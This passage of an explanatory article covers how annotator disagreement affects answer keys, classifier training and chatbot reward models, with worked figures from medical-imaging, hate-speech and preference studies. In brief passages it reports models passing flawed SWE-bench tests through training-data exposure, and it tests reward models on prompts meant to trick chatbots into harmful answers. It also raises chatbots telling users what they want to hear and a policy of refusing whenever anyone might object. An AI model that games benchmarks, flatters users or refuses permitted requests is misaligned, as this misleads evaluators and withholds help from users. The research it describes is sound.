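The two annotators start with a slightly worse record because they are in the minority. Their labels therefore count for less in the next round, which makes their record worse still. After two rounds, the computer assigns almost complete certainty to its labels for comments that divided the panel 3 to 2, and it estimates that these two annotators, who answered sincerely, miss half of all hateful comments. If the team used these figures to decide whom to rehire, it would lose everyone who held the minority view.

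The same thing would happen on a rule-based task if the two annotators were the only ones who had read the policy correctly. The labels would be identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone could distinguish the cases.

Xu and Jurgens mention a newer method, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate answer for each demographic group, which helps only if annotators' views differ by group.

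### Adjudication

Adjudication can bring in evidence that the original labels don't contain, such as an argument or a closer look at the item. Practice varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test software for reading eye images. One person labelled the images in 17 percent of the datasets, two people in 26 percent and three or more in 25 percent; the number was not reported for the rest. When graders disagreed, some teams discussed the image, some took a vote and others asked a senior clinician. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, three retina specialists labelled images separately, reconsidered the disputed ones after seeing each other's labels, and left any remaining disputes to a senior ophthalmologist.

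In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured how much discussion adds to a majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which damages blood vessels at the back of the eye. They then discussed the images on which they differed until they agreed. Judged by the final grades, each specialist alone had caught 74 to 82 percent of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote had caught 88 percent. They identified the other 12 percent only through discussion.

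Three ophthalmologists who weren't retina specialists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade sometimes differed from the final one. The most common cause, accounting for 36 percent of the differences, was missing tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20 percent involved artefacts, which can come from dust or the camera lens and look like signs of disease. Several graders can mistake the same speck of dust for disease, so voting won't reliably correct the error.

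The specialists also found that the official definitions didn't settle some borderline cases, so they agreed on more precise definitions. Part of the benefit of discussion therefore came from better guidelines. Because the final grades were the specialists' own, they reflect what the three could agree on, which isn't necessarily the true state of the eye.

A harder test is whether a different panel would reach the same answers. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, such as fractures. They then formed two panels of three, and each panel discussed its disagreements online. Majority votes were more repeatable than individual readings for all six findings. Discussion improved repeatability further for only some findings.

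An adjudicator who can see the other annotators' labels may simply follow the majority. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert had access to three colleagues' labels before making the final decision on 115 cases. The expert's decision matched the majority every time, including in the 45 cases on which the colleagues disagreed. The majority may have been right every time, but agreement from an adjudicator who hadn't seen the labels would be much better evidence of that.

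An adjudicator's background can affect the final answer. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compares an answer key in which medical experts settled disputes about errors in medical text with one in which fact checkers settled them. It suggests that the experts also draw on clinical experience, which fact checkers don't have.

Finally, the choice of items to adjudicate can bias a test. Some of the eye-image studies reviewed only cases where the software disagreed with the human grader. With two possible labels, this can raise the software's score but never lower it. Suppose the software matches the grader on 90 of 100 images, and reviewers decide that the grader was wrong on 4 of the other 10. The software's score rises to 94. But if the software and the grader also made the same mistake on 4 of the 90 images that nobody reviewed, the correct score is still 90.

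### Diagnoses that nobody can confirm

A biopsy might show what a mark on the skin is, but annotators often have only a photograph. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish between uncertainty caused by inexperienced or careless annotators and uncertainty caused by the photograph itself, which even adjudication usually can't remove.

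One study used a collection of skin photographs covering 419 conditions, with 1,949 test cases. For each case, dermatologists had listed the conditions they thought possible, from most to least likely. Earlier researchers had turned these lists into a single gold label by giving a condition one point each time it was ranked first, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, then choosing the condition with the most points.

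The choice of rule can change the answer, as a case labeled by six dermatologists shows. Three ranked hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, first or joint first. Only two did so for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. But five listed melanoma somewhere, while four listed hemangioma. Counting first places therefore makes hemangioma the answer, while counting mentions makes it melanoma. Whichever rule is used, a doctor treating this patient would want to rule out melanoma.

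Stutz and colleagues used a statistical model to generate 1,000 plausible keys from the rankings, rather than choosing one, and scored several programs against them all. In the hemangioma case, one program's three suggestions omitted melanoma and included the top condition in 70 percent of the keys. Another program suggested both hemangioma and melanoma, so its suggestions included the top condition in every key. In at least a quarter of all cases, the top condition differed between keys. A program's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable keys. A 2-point lead over another program could therefore depend on the key, although the two programs' scores might well rise and fall together.

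These figures depend on how much Stutz and colleagues trust the dermatologists. More trust makes the keys more alike. The right level of trust is hard to determine, so the researchers repeated the scoring at several levels.

A team can also look for doubtful cases among those that programs misclassify. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five types of neural network on skin images. They selected 190 images that all five misclassified and 80 that all five classified correctly. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed the images without seeing the dataset's labels. Kappa between their diagnoses and those labels was 0.61 for the images the networks got right and 0.08 for the others.

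Some of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the images. If a label is wrong, a good network will appear to misclassify the image, and good dermatologists will disagree with the label too. But many of the misclassified images were probably also hard to read. The dermatologists agreed with each other less on these images (Fleiss' kappa of 0.28) than on the ones the networks got right (0.46), and wrong labels alone should not have caused that difference. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise of poor quality.

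### Errors in answer keys

Errors in an answer key can change which program looks best. If 6 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect program scores 94 percent, while one that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes can score 100.

Errors in the labels can also hide a program's improvement. Krause and colleagues trained their program on sharper images and tested how well it detected retinopathy of any severity. The program improved by only about 1 percent when judged by the specialists' majority vote, but its score rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged by the grades they had settled through discussion. A score of 1 would mean that the program always ranked a diseased eye above a healthy one. A developer who had only the majority vote might have decided that sharper images weren't worth using.

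In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. A program flagged labels that a trained model confidently contradicted, and crowdworkers then checked them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets.

A more recent audit found faults in an answer key that experts had already checked. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, and its key is a set of hidden tests that a model's code must pass. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

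The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5 percent, the tests required particular details of the solution and so rejected working code. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. The best models were scoring about 81 percent at the time, so faulty tests may have accounted for most of their remaining failures. Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the problems or their solutions during training. GPT-5.2, for example, had learned from a program's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the problem description didn't clearly specify. On such problems, the benchmark partly measured what models had seen in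 training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page marks it as flawed.

These faults remained even though three independent reviewers had checked each problem. Disagreement between reviewers can reveal a fault that one of them notices, but not one that they all miss. All three may easily assume that the function name is obvious if they read the problem alongside its solution. The faults were discovered because a strong model kept failing and OpenAI then paid for a closer review.

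If a test wrongly accepts bad code, models will appear to solve the problem, and an audit of their failures won't include it. The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. To estimate the error rate for a whole benchmark, auditors need a random sample that includes problems the models passed.

### Items that stay unresolved

Some items remain in doubt after a vote, a discussion and an expert's opinion. The simplest course is to mark them as unresolved, so that later users don't mistake a guess for a settled label. *The problem with the 'truth'*, a paper on diagnosing endometriosis, recommends recording how likely the disease is, rather than a yes or no, when the evidence conflicts.

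The website still has to decide whether to remove a comment marked as unresolved, and the best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly removing a comment is twice as bad as wrongly leaving one up, the filter should remove only comments that are more than two-thirds likely to be hateful. The comment that A called hateful and B and C did not has a 63 percent probability of being hateful, so it would stay up, but the dataset should still record it as uncertain.

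Some teams treat disagreement as a sign of difficulty and leave out the most disputed items, or put them in a separate test set, as Kraus and Kroll describe. This makes the answer key more trustworthy but changes what the test measures. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans on which senior radiologists couldn't reach a confident diagnosis. Its results therefore apply to clear scans, but hospitals also have to read unclear ones.

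*Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compares a program with dermatologists at identifying skin conditions, counting an answer as correct if the right condition was among the first three suggestions. In one of its two datasets, the program scored 82 percent and dermatologists 92 percent on cases where a panel of dermatologists had agreed unanimously. Where the panel had disagreed completely, the scores were 63 and 62 percent. Testing only on unanimous cases would raise both scores and show a 10-point gap that disappears on cases where the panel disagreed completely. The gold labels for those cases are also the least certain, so errors in the labels may partly explain the lower scores.

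Excluding doubtful cases can also leave a test badly unbalanced. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a panel of radiologists regraded 50 X-rays for osteoarthritis. Half were originally labeled healthy and half arthritic, but the panel placed 23 in the doubtful grade between the two. The main analysis excluded those 23, leaving 21 arthritic images and 6 healthy ones, so a program that always answered "arthritis" would have been right 78 percent of the time.

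Excluding items can leave the harder cases. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had to cut 318 usable cases to 78, partly because of how the public dataset stored the diagnoses. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the 240 excluded. A team that excludes items should therefore report how they differ from the ones it kept.

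If the team wants an overall figure, such as the share of comments that are hateful, it can keep the unresolved items and calculate bounds. Nakamura and colleagues propose counting all ambiguous texts as negative to get the lowest possible figure, then counting them all as positive to get the highest. Suppose that 28 of 100 comments are clearly hateful, 42 are clearly not and 30 are ambiguous:

- lower bound = 28 / 100 = 28%
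- upper bound = (28 + 30) / 100 = 58%

The team can say that more than a quarter of the comments are hateful, but not whether most are. If the guidelines had required annotators to choose "not hateful" when in doubt, the team would have reported 28 percent, with no sign that the figure could be twice as high.

In a large collection, people can't check every text for ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between language models as a rough substitute and correct it with a random sample that people have checked. Suppose the models disagree on 20 percent of all comments. In a random sample of 200, they disagree on 40, but people judge 50 to be ambiguous. The models' count is 10 too low, or 5 percent of the sample, so the estimated share of ambiguous comments rises from 20 to 25 percent. The upper and lower bounds are then 25 percentage points apart.

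In its simplest form, the method assumes that the labels on all the clear texts are correct. It also relies on people to recognise ambiguous texts. Calling a clear text ambiguous only makes the bounds wider than necessary, but overlooking an ambiguous one may make them too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise people to treat a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label.

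They tried the method on 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches, using an earlier study of which countries present climate change as a security threat. Of 200 passages they checked by hand, 24 (12 percent) were ambiguous. Two standard methods that give every passage a single label produced precise estimates of how a country's position affects its language. But choosing different defensible labels for just the ambiguous passages could turn a positive effect into a negative one.

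## Training a model on labels that conflict

Classifiers produce probabilities, so the website team can train one on all five annotators' labels without choosing a single label for each comment. The filter still has to remove each comment or leave it up, but the team can decide later how to turn the classifier's predictions into those decisions.

The team has four main options. For the comment that three annotators marked hateful and two marked not hateful, they work out as follows.

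| The model learns to predict | Prediction for the comment | What this keeps | What this loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gold label | Hateful | The most common label | The size of the minority |
| A soft label, which is the label distribution | 60 percent hateful | The size of the minority | Who was in it |
| Each annotator's label | Hateful for three particular people, not hateful for the other two | Each person's pattern of judgement | Nothing, but it takes many labels per person |
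| Each group's labels | Separate percentages for, say, younger and older people | Differences between groups | Differences within groups |

Suppose 20 comments demand that immigrants leave, and five annotators split 3 to 2 on each. The soft label is 0.6 for all 20, whether the same two people dissent every time or a different two each time. Only a model of individual annotators can learn that the same two consistently disagree with the majority. Xu and Jurgens found that research has moved from predicting a consensus to predicting individuals' labels, then groups' labels, and recently whole distributions of labels, though few works predict distributions yet.

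### How a soft label changes the target

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss function, which measures how far its predictions are from their targets. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the target for label *k*, *q*ₖ is the probability the model gives that label, and the sum runs over all labels. With a gold label, *p* is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rest. With a soft label, *p* is the share of annotators who chose each one. If *q* is the predicted probability that the 3-to-2 comment is hateful, the losses are

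gold label: −ln *q*

soft label: −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

| Predicted probability of "hateful" | Loss with the gold label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the gold label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so training pushes the prediction towards 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 0.6 and rises steeply beyond it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score, before it becomes a probability, is *q* − *p*, where *q* is the prediction and *p* is the label's value. At a prediction of 0.6, the gradient is −0.4 for the gold label, which still pushes the score up, and 0 for the soft label.

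A model learns from many similar comments, which softens the effect of gold labels. If 60 percent of the population would call each of these comments hateful, the majority of a five-person panel will label 68 percent of them hateful. A model that can't tell the comments apart will learn a probability of 0.68, which is fairly close to 0.60. With panels of 101, it would learn about 0.98. Majority labels therefore exaggerate the consensus more as panels get larger.

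### Experiments with soft labels

The best-known early evidence comes from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 tiny photographs, about 51 per image, in a dataset called CIFAR-10H. People chose between ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. The researchers then trained eight neural network designs on either the usual gold labels or the label distributions. Training on the distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on new images of the same kind, and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on images further from the training data, such as zebras that counted as horses. The networks trained on distributions were also much less confident when they were wrong.

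Each photograph shows one thing, so the label distributions reflect how hard that thing is to recognise, not differences of opinion. They also show which mistakes are reasonable. A network can learn from them that a blurred cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of target on three datasets by training a small classifier on top of a fixed, already trained model. The last column gives the KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions match the annotators' distribution exactly.

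| Data | Labels per item | Accuracy, gold and soft | Divergence, gold and soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, a subset with more disputed images | 50 | 78.5% and 78.1% | 0.60 and 0.41 |
| ChaosNLI, inference pairs | 100 | 51.8% and 55.3% | 0.37 and 0.32 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% and 52.0% | 0.43 and 0.36 |

Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' distribution on all three datasets but raised accuracy only on ChaosNLI. The original annotators had split 3 to 2 on the ChaosNLI pairs, so a single gold label leaves out an unusual amount of information about their judgments. Singh and colleagues report that divergence fell by 32 percent on average, but in their own figures 32 percent is the fall for the images alone. Divergence fell by 13 percent for ChaosNLI and 16 percent for politeness, so the average across the three datasets is about 20 percent.

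A team can get much the same effect without soft labels by showing the model one annotator's label at a time. For the 3-to-2 comment, a randomly drawn label is "hateful" 60 percent of the time, with a loss of −ln *q*, and "not hateful" 40 percent of the time, with a loss of −ln(1 − *q*). The average loss is exactly the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tried this on CIFAR-10H in *Same Target, Different Basins*, drawing a new label for every image in each pass through the data. On held-out images, the average soft-label loss was 0.51 after training on either soft labels or randomly drawn labels, and 0.73 after training on majority labels.

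When they cut the data to five votes per image, drawing labels did slightly better than soft labels, with a loss of 0.56 compared with 0.59. Five votes give only a rough estimate of the full distribution, and a network trained on soft labels sees the same estimate in every pass, so it may fit the estimate's errors. The comparison used only five training runs per method, but drawn labels did better in all five. Most projects have about five labels per item or fewer, so this result is more relevant to them than the one with 51.

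The evidence is weaker in Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated, and annotators often disagree about whether a tweet contains one. On 149 test tweets, a model trained on soft labels found 36 of the 51 enthymemes (70.6 percent), while one trained on majority labels found 31 (60.8 percent). In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, training on soft labels instead lowered the share found from 67.1 to 64.8 percent, although it raised overall accuracy in both tests.

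The two models differed in more than their treatment of disagreement. The soft labels came from Dawid and Skene's method, which can turn a divided vote into near certainty. Pastor and Oostdijk also changed the loss function, and they acknowledge that their preliminary results do not isolate the effect of the information about disagreement.

### When soft labels don't help

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found no gain in accuracy from training on soft labels instead of majority labels. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Both models matched the majority label on 69.1 percent of test posts. On posts that had divided the workers, the model trained on majority labels matched it on 57.9 percent and the one trained on soft labels on 57.7 percent. They conclude that the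 remedy has to come before training, in the design of the annotation, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm.

That may be good advice, but the score they used could hardly have shown an improvement. Suppose 60 percent of people would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. If three annotators split 2 to 1 on such posts, the majority would choose "hateful" 60 percent of the time, so a model that always gave the population's preferred answer would match the majority on only 60 percent of them. A score of 58 percent may therefore be close to the best possible. Soft labels did reduce the model's average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it was wrong on posts where annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive".

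*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports the effects on disputed and undisputed items separately. The researchers collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled that dialect's comments as sexist or not. They trained two language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels. The average F1 over both labels was between 0.75 and 0.76 for all three methods. The average gap between the predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes was 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with soft labels and just under 24 with individual labels. Most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

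Training on soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models had apparently become less confident in all their predictions without learning which comments would divide people. That change would do little to help a moderator find disputed comments for review.

Bazaid and Zubiaga also tried a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with 24 labelled examples in its instructions. They asked it either whether a comment was sexist or how many of three Arabic speakers had called it sexist. Asking for a count reduced the gap in vote share from 23 to 20 points and slightly improved the model's yes-or-no decisions. The best of the trained models had a gap of 22 points on the same comments.

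Soft labels can also reduce accuracy. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), soft labels matched the annotators' uncertainty more closely than gold labels did but gave a lower F1. If a team needs only a yes-or-no answer, soft labels may not be worth the extra annotators. They are more useful when the team uses the probability itself, for example to send doubtful comments to a person.

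### Errors in the distribution

A soft label includes everyone's mistakes. Suppose a share *s* of people sincerely consider a comment hateful, and each annotator hits the wrong key with probability *e*. The expected share of "hateful" labels is

*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)*e*

If annotators mislabel 8 percent of easy items, roughly the error rate of Nie, Zhou and Bansal's screened crowdworkers, a comment that nobody considers hateful gets an average soft label of 0.08, and one that everybody considers hateful gets 0.92. The model learns these numbers as if 8 percent of people dissented on every obvious case. By contrast, the majority label from five such annotators would be wrong on fewer than 1 percent of the obvious comments. Majority labels may therefore be the better target for a factual task with occasional random mistakes.

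Shared mistakes do more damage than independent ones. If two of five annotators misread the guidelines in the same way, all the affected comments get a soft label of 0.6 or 0.4. The model then predicts that people will disagree wherever the misreading applies.

The team should therefore remove errors before it calculates the label distribution, for example by having annotators review their own labels, as in VariErr. Soft labels made from the remaining labels should be closer to real differences of judgement. Deleting every minority label would also reduce errors, but the result would be the same as a majority vote.

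### Predicting individual annotators

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a separate part of the model. A language model called BERT turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each annotator, known as a head, turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. The training loss is

loss = −Σ ln *q*ᵢⱼ

where *q*ᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to the label that annotator *j* chose for item *i*. The sum includes only labels that people actually gave. Each head thus learns from one person's labels, while the shared part learns from everyone's.

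One argument for this design is that majority labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is consistent. If two posts contain the same phrase and a different group labels each one, the majority may call one post hateful and the other not, and the model then has to fit both labels.

The researchers tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled by 18 people. The majority vote of the heads' predictions had an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Of the posts the multi-head model flagged, 59 percent were hateful according to the majority of annotators, compared with 50 percent for the majority-label model. But it found fewer of the hateful posts (60 percent rather than 69), so site operators who worry most about missing hate might still prefer the majority-label model. Training the multi-head model took 22 minutes, compared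 with 20 for the majority-label model and 158 for eighteen separate models. The separate models also performed worse, because each was trained on only one person's labels.

Later results have been mixed, partly because some annotators gave their heads little to learn from.

| Data | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Majority labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab posts | 18 | 4,807 on average | F1 of 57.3 | F1 of 59.5 |
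| GoEmotions, six emotions | 82 | 2,371 on average, but under 100 for some | Better on four | Better on two |
| GoEmotions, most active annotators only | 53 | More than 1,000 | Better on two | Better on four |
| Arabic comments | 3 per dialect | About 1,500 in training | F1 of 75.1 | F1 of 75.5 |
| HateXplain | 106 | At least 50 in training | 69.1% accuracy | 68.8% accuracy |

On HateXplain's disputed posts, accuracy fell from 57.9 to 54.5 percent. Muhumuza and colleagues also note that they averaged all the heads to get a final answer, which can hide a minority view that individual heads have learned. The averaged model did at least have lower confidence, at 0.50 when it was wrong on posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive".

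On the Gab posts, the heads' disagreement followed the real annotators' disagreement more closely than an ordinary model's confidence did. The heads also disagreed more on posts the model got wrong, averaging 0.17 on a scale up to 0.25, compared with 0.05 on posts it got right. A team could send posts to human moderators when the heads disagree.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) predicts people's explanations along with their labels. One of its two datasets, VariErr, has four annotators. On this dataset, the small language model Qwen3-4B predicted 47 percent of an annotator's labels correctly when given only the annotator's number. With a written profile and 50 examples of that person's work, it got 55 percent right. After training on the person's labels and explanations, it reached 64 percent, though some of this gain may come from learning the task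 rather than the person.

An annotator's individual habits are hard to see in a single explanation. A classifier could name the author of the annotators' real explanations 57 percent of the time from one explanation and 96 percent of the time from the average of 50, compared with 25 percent by chance. Chen and colleagues tried to make the model imitate each annotator more closely by training it to prefer that person's explanation over a colleague's explanation for the same label. Another language model could then match a prediction to the right annotator 33 percent of the time on VariErr, up from 30 percent. On the other dataset, in which people rated how closely two questions matched, the figure rose from 51 to 56 percent.

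Some of these habits, such as writing long explanations, are matters of style and don't reflect the person's judgement. The method also needs hundreds of labels from each person and a separate set of trained adjustments for each, so it doesn't suit projects with thousands of annotators or annotators who have just joined. An accurate imitation may reveal an annotator's politics or background, and Chen and colleagues call for the annotator's consent.

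### Predicting groups

Pooling similar annotators gives the model more data for each prediction. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender and similar demographic traits hardly improved predictions of individual labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups people who tend to give the same labels and trains the model to predict each cluster's answer. It reports better results than either majority labels or separate predictions for every annotator, and uses fewer resources than modelling everyone. People in a cluster may share either a view or a mistake, so someone should read their labels before treating the cluster as representing a point of view.

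For large crowds, Xu and Jurgens describe a different design, in which the model receives the text together with a list of numbers representing the annotator. Annotators with similar lists get similar predictions, so the model can learn from people who labelled only a few items. In one such method, jury learning, the team chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. For a comment about immigrants, the team could specify a jury that includes several immigrants. The prediction will be poor if few immigrants labelled the training data, and the team still has to decide whose judgement should count.

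### Why a split preference is ambiguous

Reward models for chatbots learn from choices between two answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score *r* and converts the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, the best fit is a probability of 0.6, so

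*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The gap is the same no matter how much the annotators care. Suppose the annotators in the table could rate their satisfaction with each answer from 0 to 10.

| | Three annotators' ratings of A and B | Two annotators' ratings of A and B | Average for A and B | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply divided | 9 and 1 | 1 and 9 | 5.8 and 4.2 | 0.41 |
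| Nearly indifferent | 5.1 and 5.0 | 5.0 and 5.1 | 5.06 and 5.04 | 0.41 |
| Mild majority, strong minority | 5.1 and 5.0 | 1 and 9 | 3.5 and 6.6 | 0.41 |

In the last case, A gets the higher reward even though B would leave people far more satisfied on average. The reward model can't distinguish this case from the other two because the five recorded choices are identical in all three.

If the developer reduces the labels to the majority choice before training, the target becomes 1, and training pushes the reward gap between A and B up without limit. But even a gap of 0.41 can have a large effect on the chatbot. Developers usually train the chatbot to earn high rewards while penalising it for departing from its original behaviour. If the original chatbot gave A and B equally often and the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off is to give A 1.5^(1/β) times as often as B. The chatbot then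 reproduces the 60–40 split when β is 1, but gives A about 98 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reward models trained on comparisons by people with different preferences. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. The paper proves that, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others.

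This can overturn a majority. Suppose three annotators rank A first, B second and C last, while two rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. The reward model scores B above A, although three of the five annotators prefer A. B is arguably a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But A would have won if C had not been among the answers. The three could also make A win by falsely ranking B last, which would reduce B's average to 0.4, so annotators who know how the system works have a reason to misreport.

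Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favor answers that omit the grants. This saves most users a little reading but may keep poorer students from going to college. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ratings would provide the missing information, but the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

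### Reward models that predict disagreement

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, for example as a mean and a variance. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data did not show which criterion applied to each pair. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

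| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, judged by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, judged by the low end of the range | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for several scores, judged by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
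| Probabilities for several scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores helped only when the researchers also judged answers by the low end of the range. A harmful answer to a trick question scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its range is wide, and judging it by the low end rules it out. However, the disagreement in these data came from two sets of instructions, so a developer could handle it more simply by recording which instructions applied.

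Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test how reward models handle disagreement between people. One model, trained on pooled HelpSteer2 ratings, predicted each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer and 0.86 when most called it a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one answer and some the other, the scores still differed by 1.34 points, almost as much as when annotators agreed.

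Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's didn't solve this. The gaps between the answers' scores also shrank for pairs on which people agreed, much as soft labels made the Arabic models less confident in all their predictions. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a reward model ranked a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than an undisputed one. The Bradley–Terry models trained on all the choices did so 44 percent of the time on MultiPref and 49 percent on HelpSteer2, where chance would give 50 percent.

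The researchers' mean-and-variance model uses the strength of each preference, which these datasets record. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. Nearly indifferent annotators produce ties and slight preferences, which fit a small variance, while sharply divided annotators produce strong preferences in both directions, which need a large variance. The model can therefore distinguish these two cases even when both produce a 3-to-2 vote.

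This model ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual choices as accurately as the standard models. The earlier mean-and-variance method, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, scored 55 and 57 percent and predicted choices much less accurately. A version that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 did best, with 65 percent on HelpSteer2. That is accurate enough to help choose which pairs to show to more annotators, but far too unreliable to decide which answers are controversial.

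### One consistent behaviour or several

When people disagree, a developer still has to decide what the model will do, and one option is to set a fixed policy. Zhang and colleagues mention refusing whenever anyone would consider an answer unsafe, and asking for clarification when a request is unclear. With a fixed policy, users know what to expect, two people who make the same request get the same treatment, and critics can read the policy and object to it.

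Supporters of pluralism object that a single behaviour for everybody is usually the one the majority prefers. The students who needed to hear about Pell Grants would get the same answer as everyone else, which would be wrong for them. Defenders of a fixed policy can reply that this is a reason to write a better policy, for example one that requires the chatbot to mention financial aid. That works if the developer notices the problem, which is easier to see in individual preferences than in a single pooled score.

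Alternatively, a model can accommodate several views. A chatbot can give more than one answer in its reply or adapt to the person asking. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that an international platform could use one model with heads for different value systems instead of imposing one culture's standards everywhere. This would be easy for many disputes, including the common ones about length, since giving one user short answers and another long ones harms neither.

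Critics of adaptation question how the model would know what a user wants. Inferring it from age or ethnicity invites stereotypes, and those traits predict individual judgements badly. A chatbot that adapts to people's beliefs may also tell them what they want to hear about matters of fact. Letting users choose settings avoids guessing, but someone must still decide which settings to offer, and a user's preference doesn't justify giving instructions for making a weapon.

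Removing a public comment affects every reader, which limits the choice further. The website could remove comments under a single published rule and let each reader hide more, based on predictions of how annotators who share that reader's views would label them. Two readers who disagree about "These people should all go back where they came from" could then see different pages. The website would still have to choose what new visitors see before they change any settings.

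## Evaluating models and automated graders when people disagree

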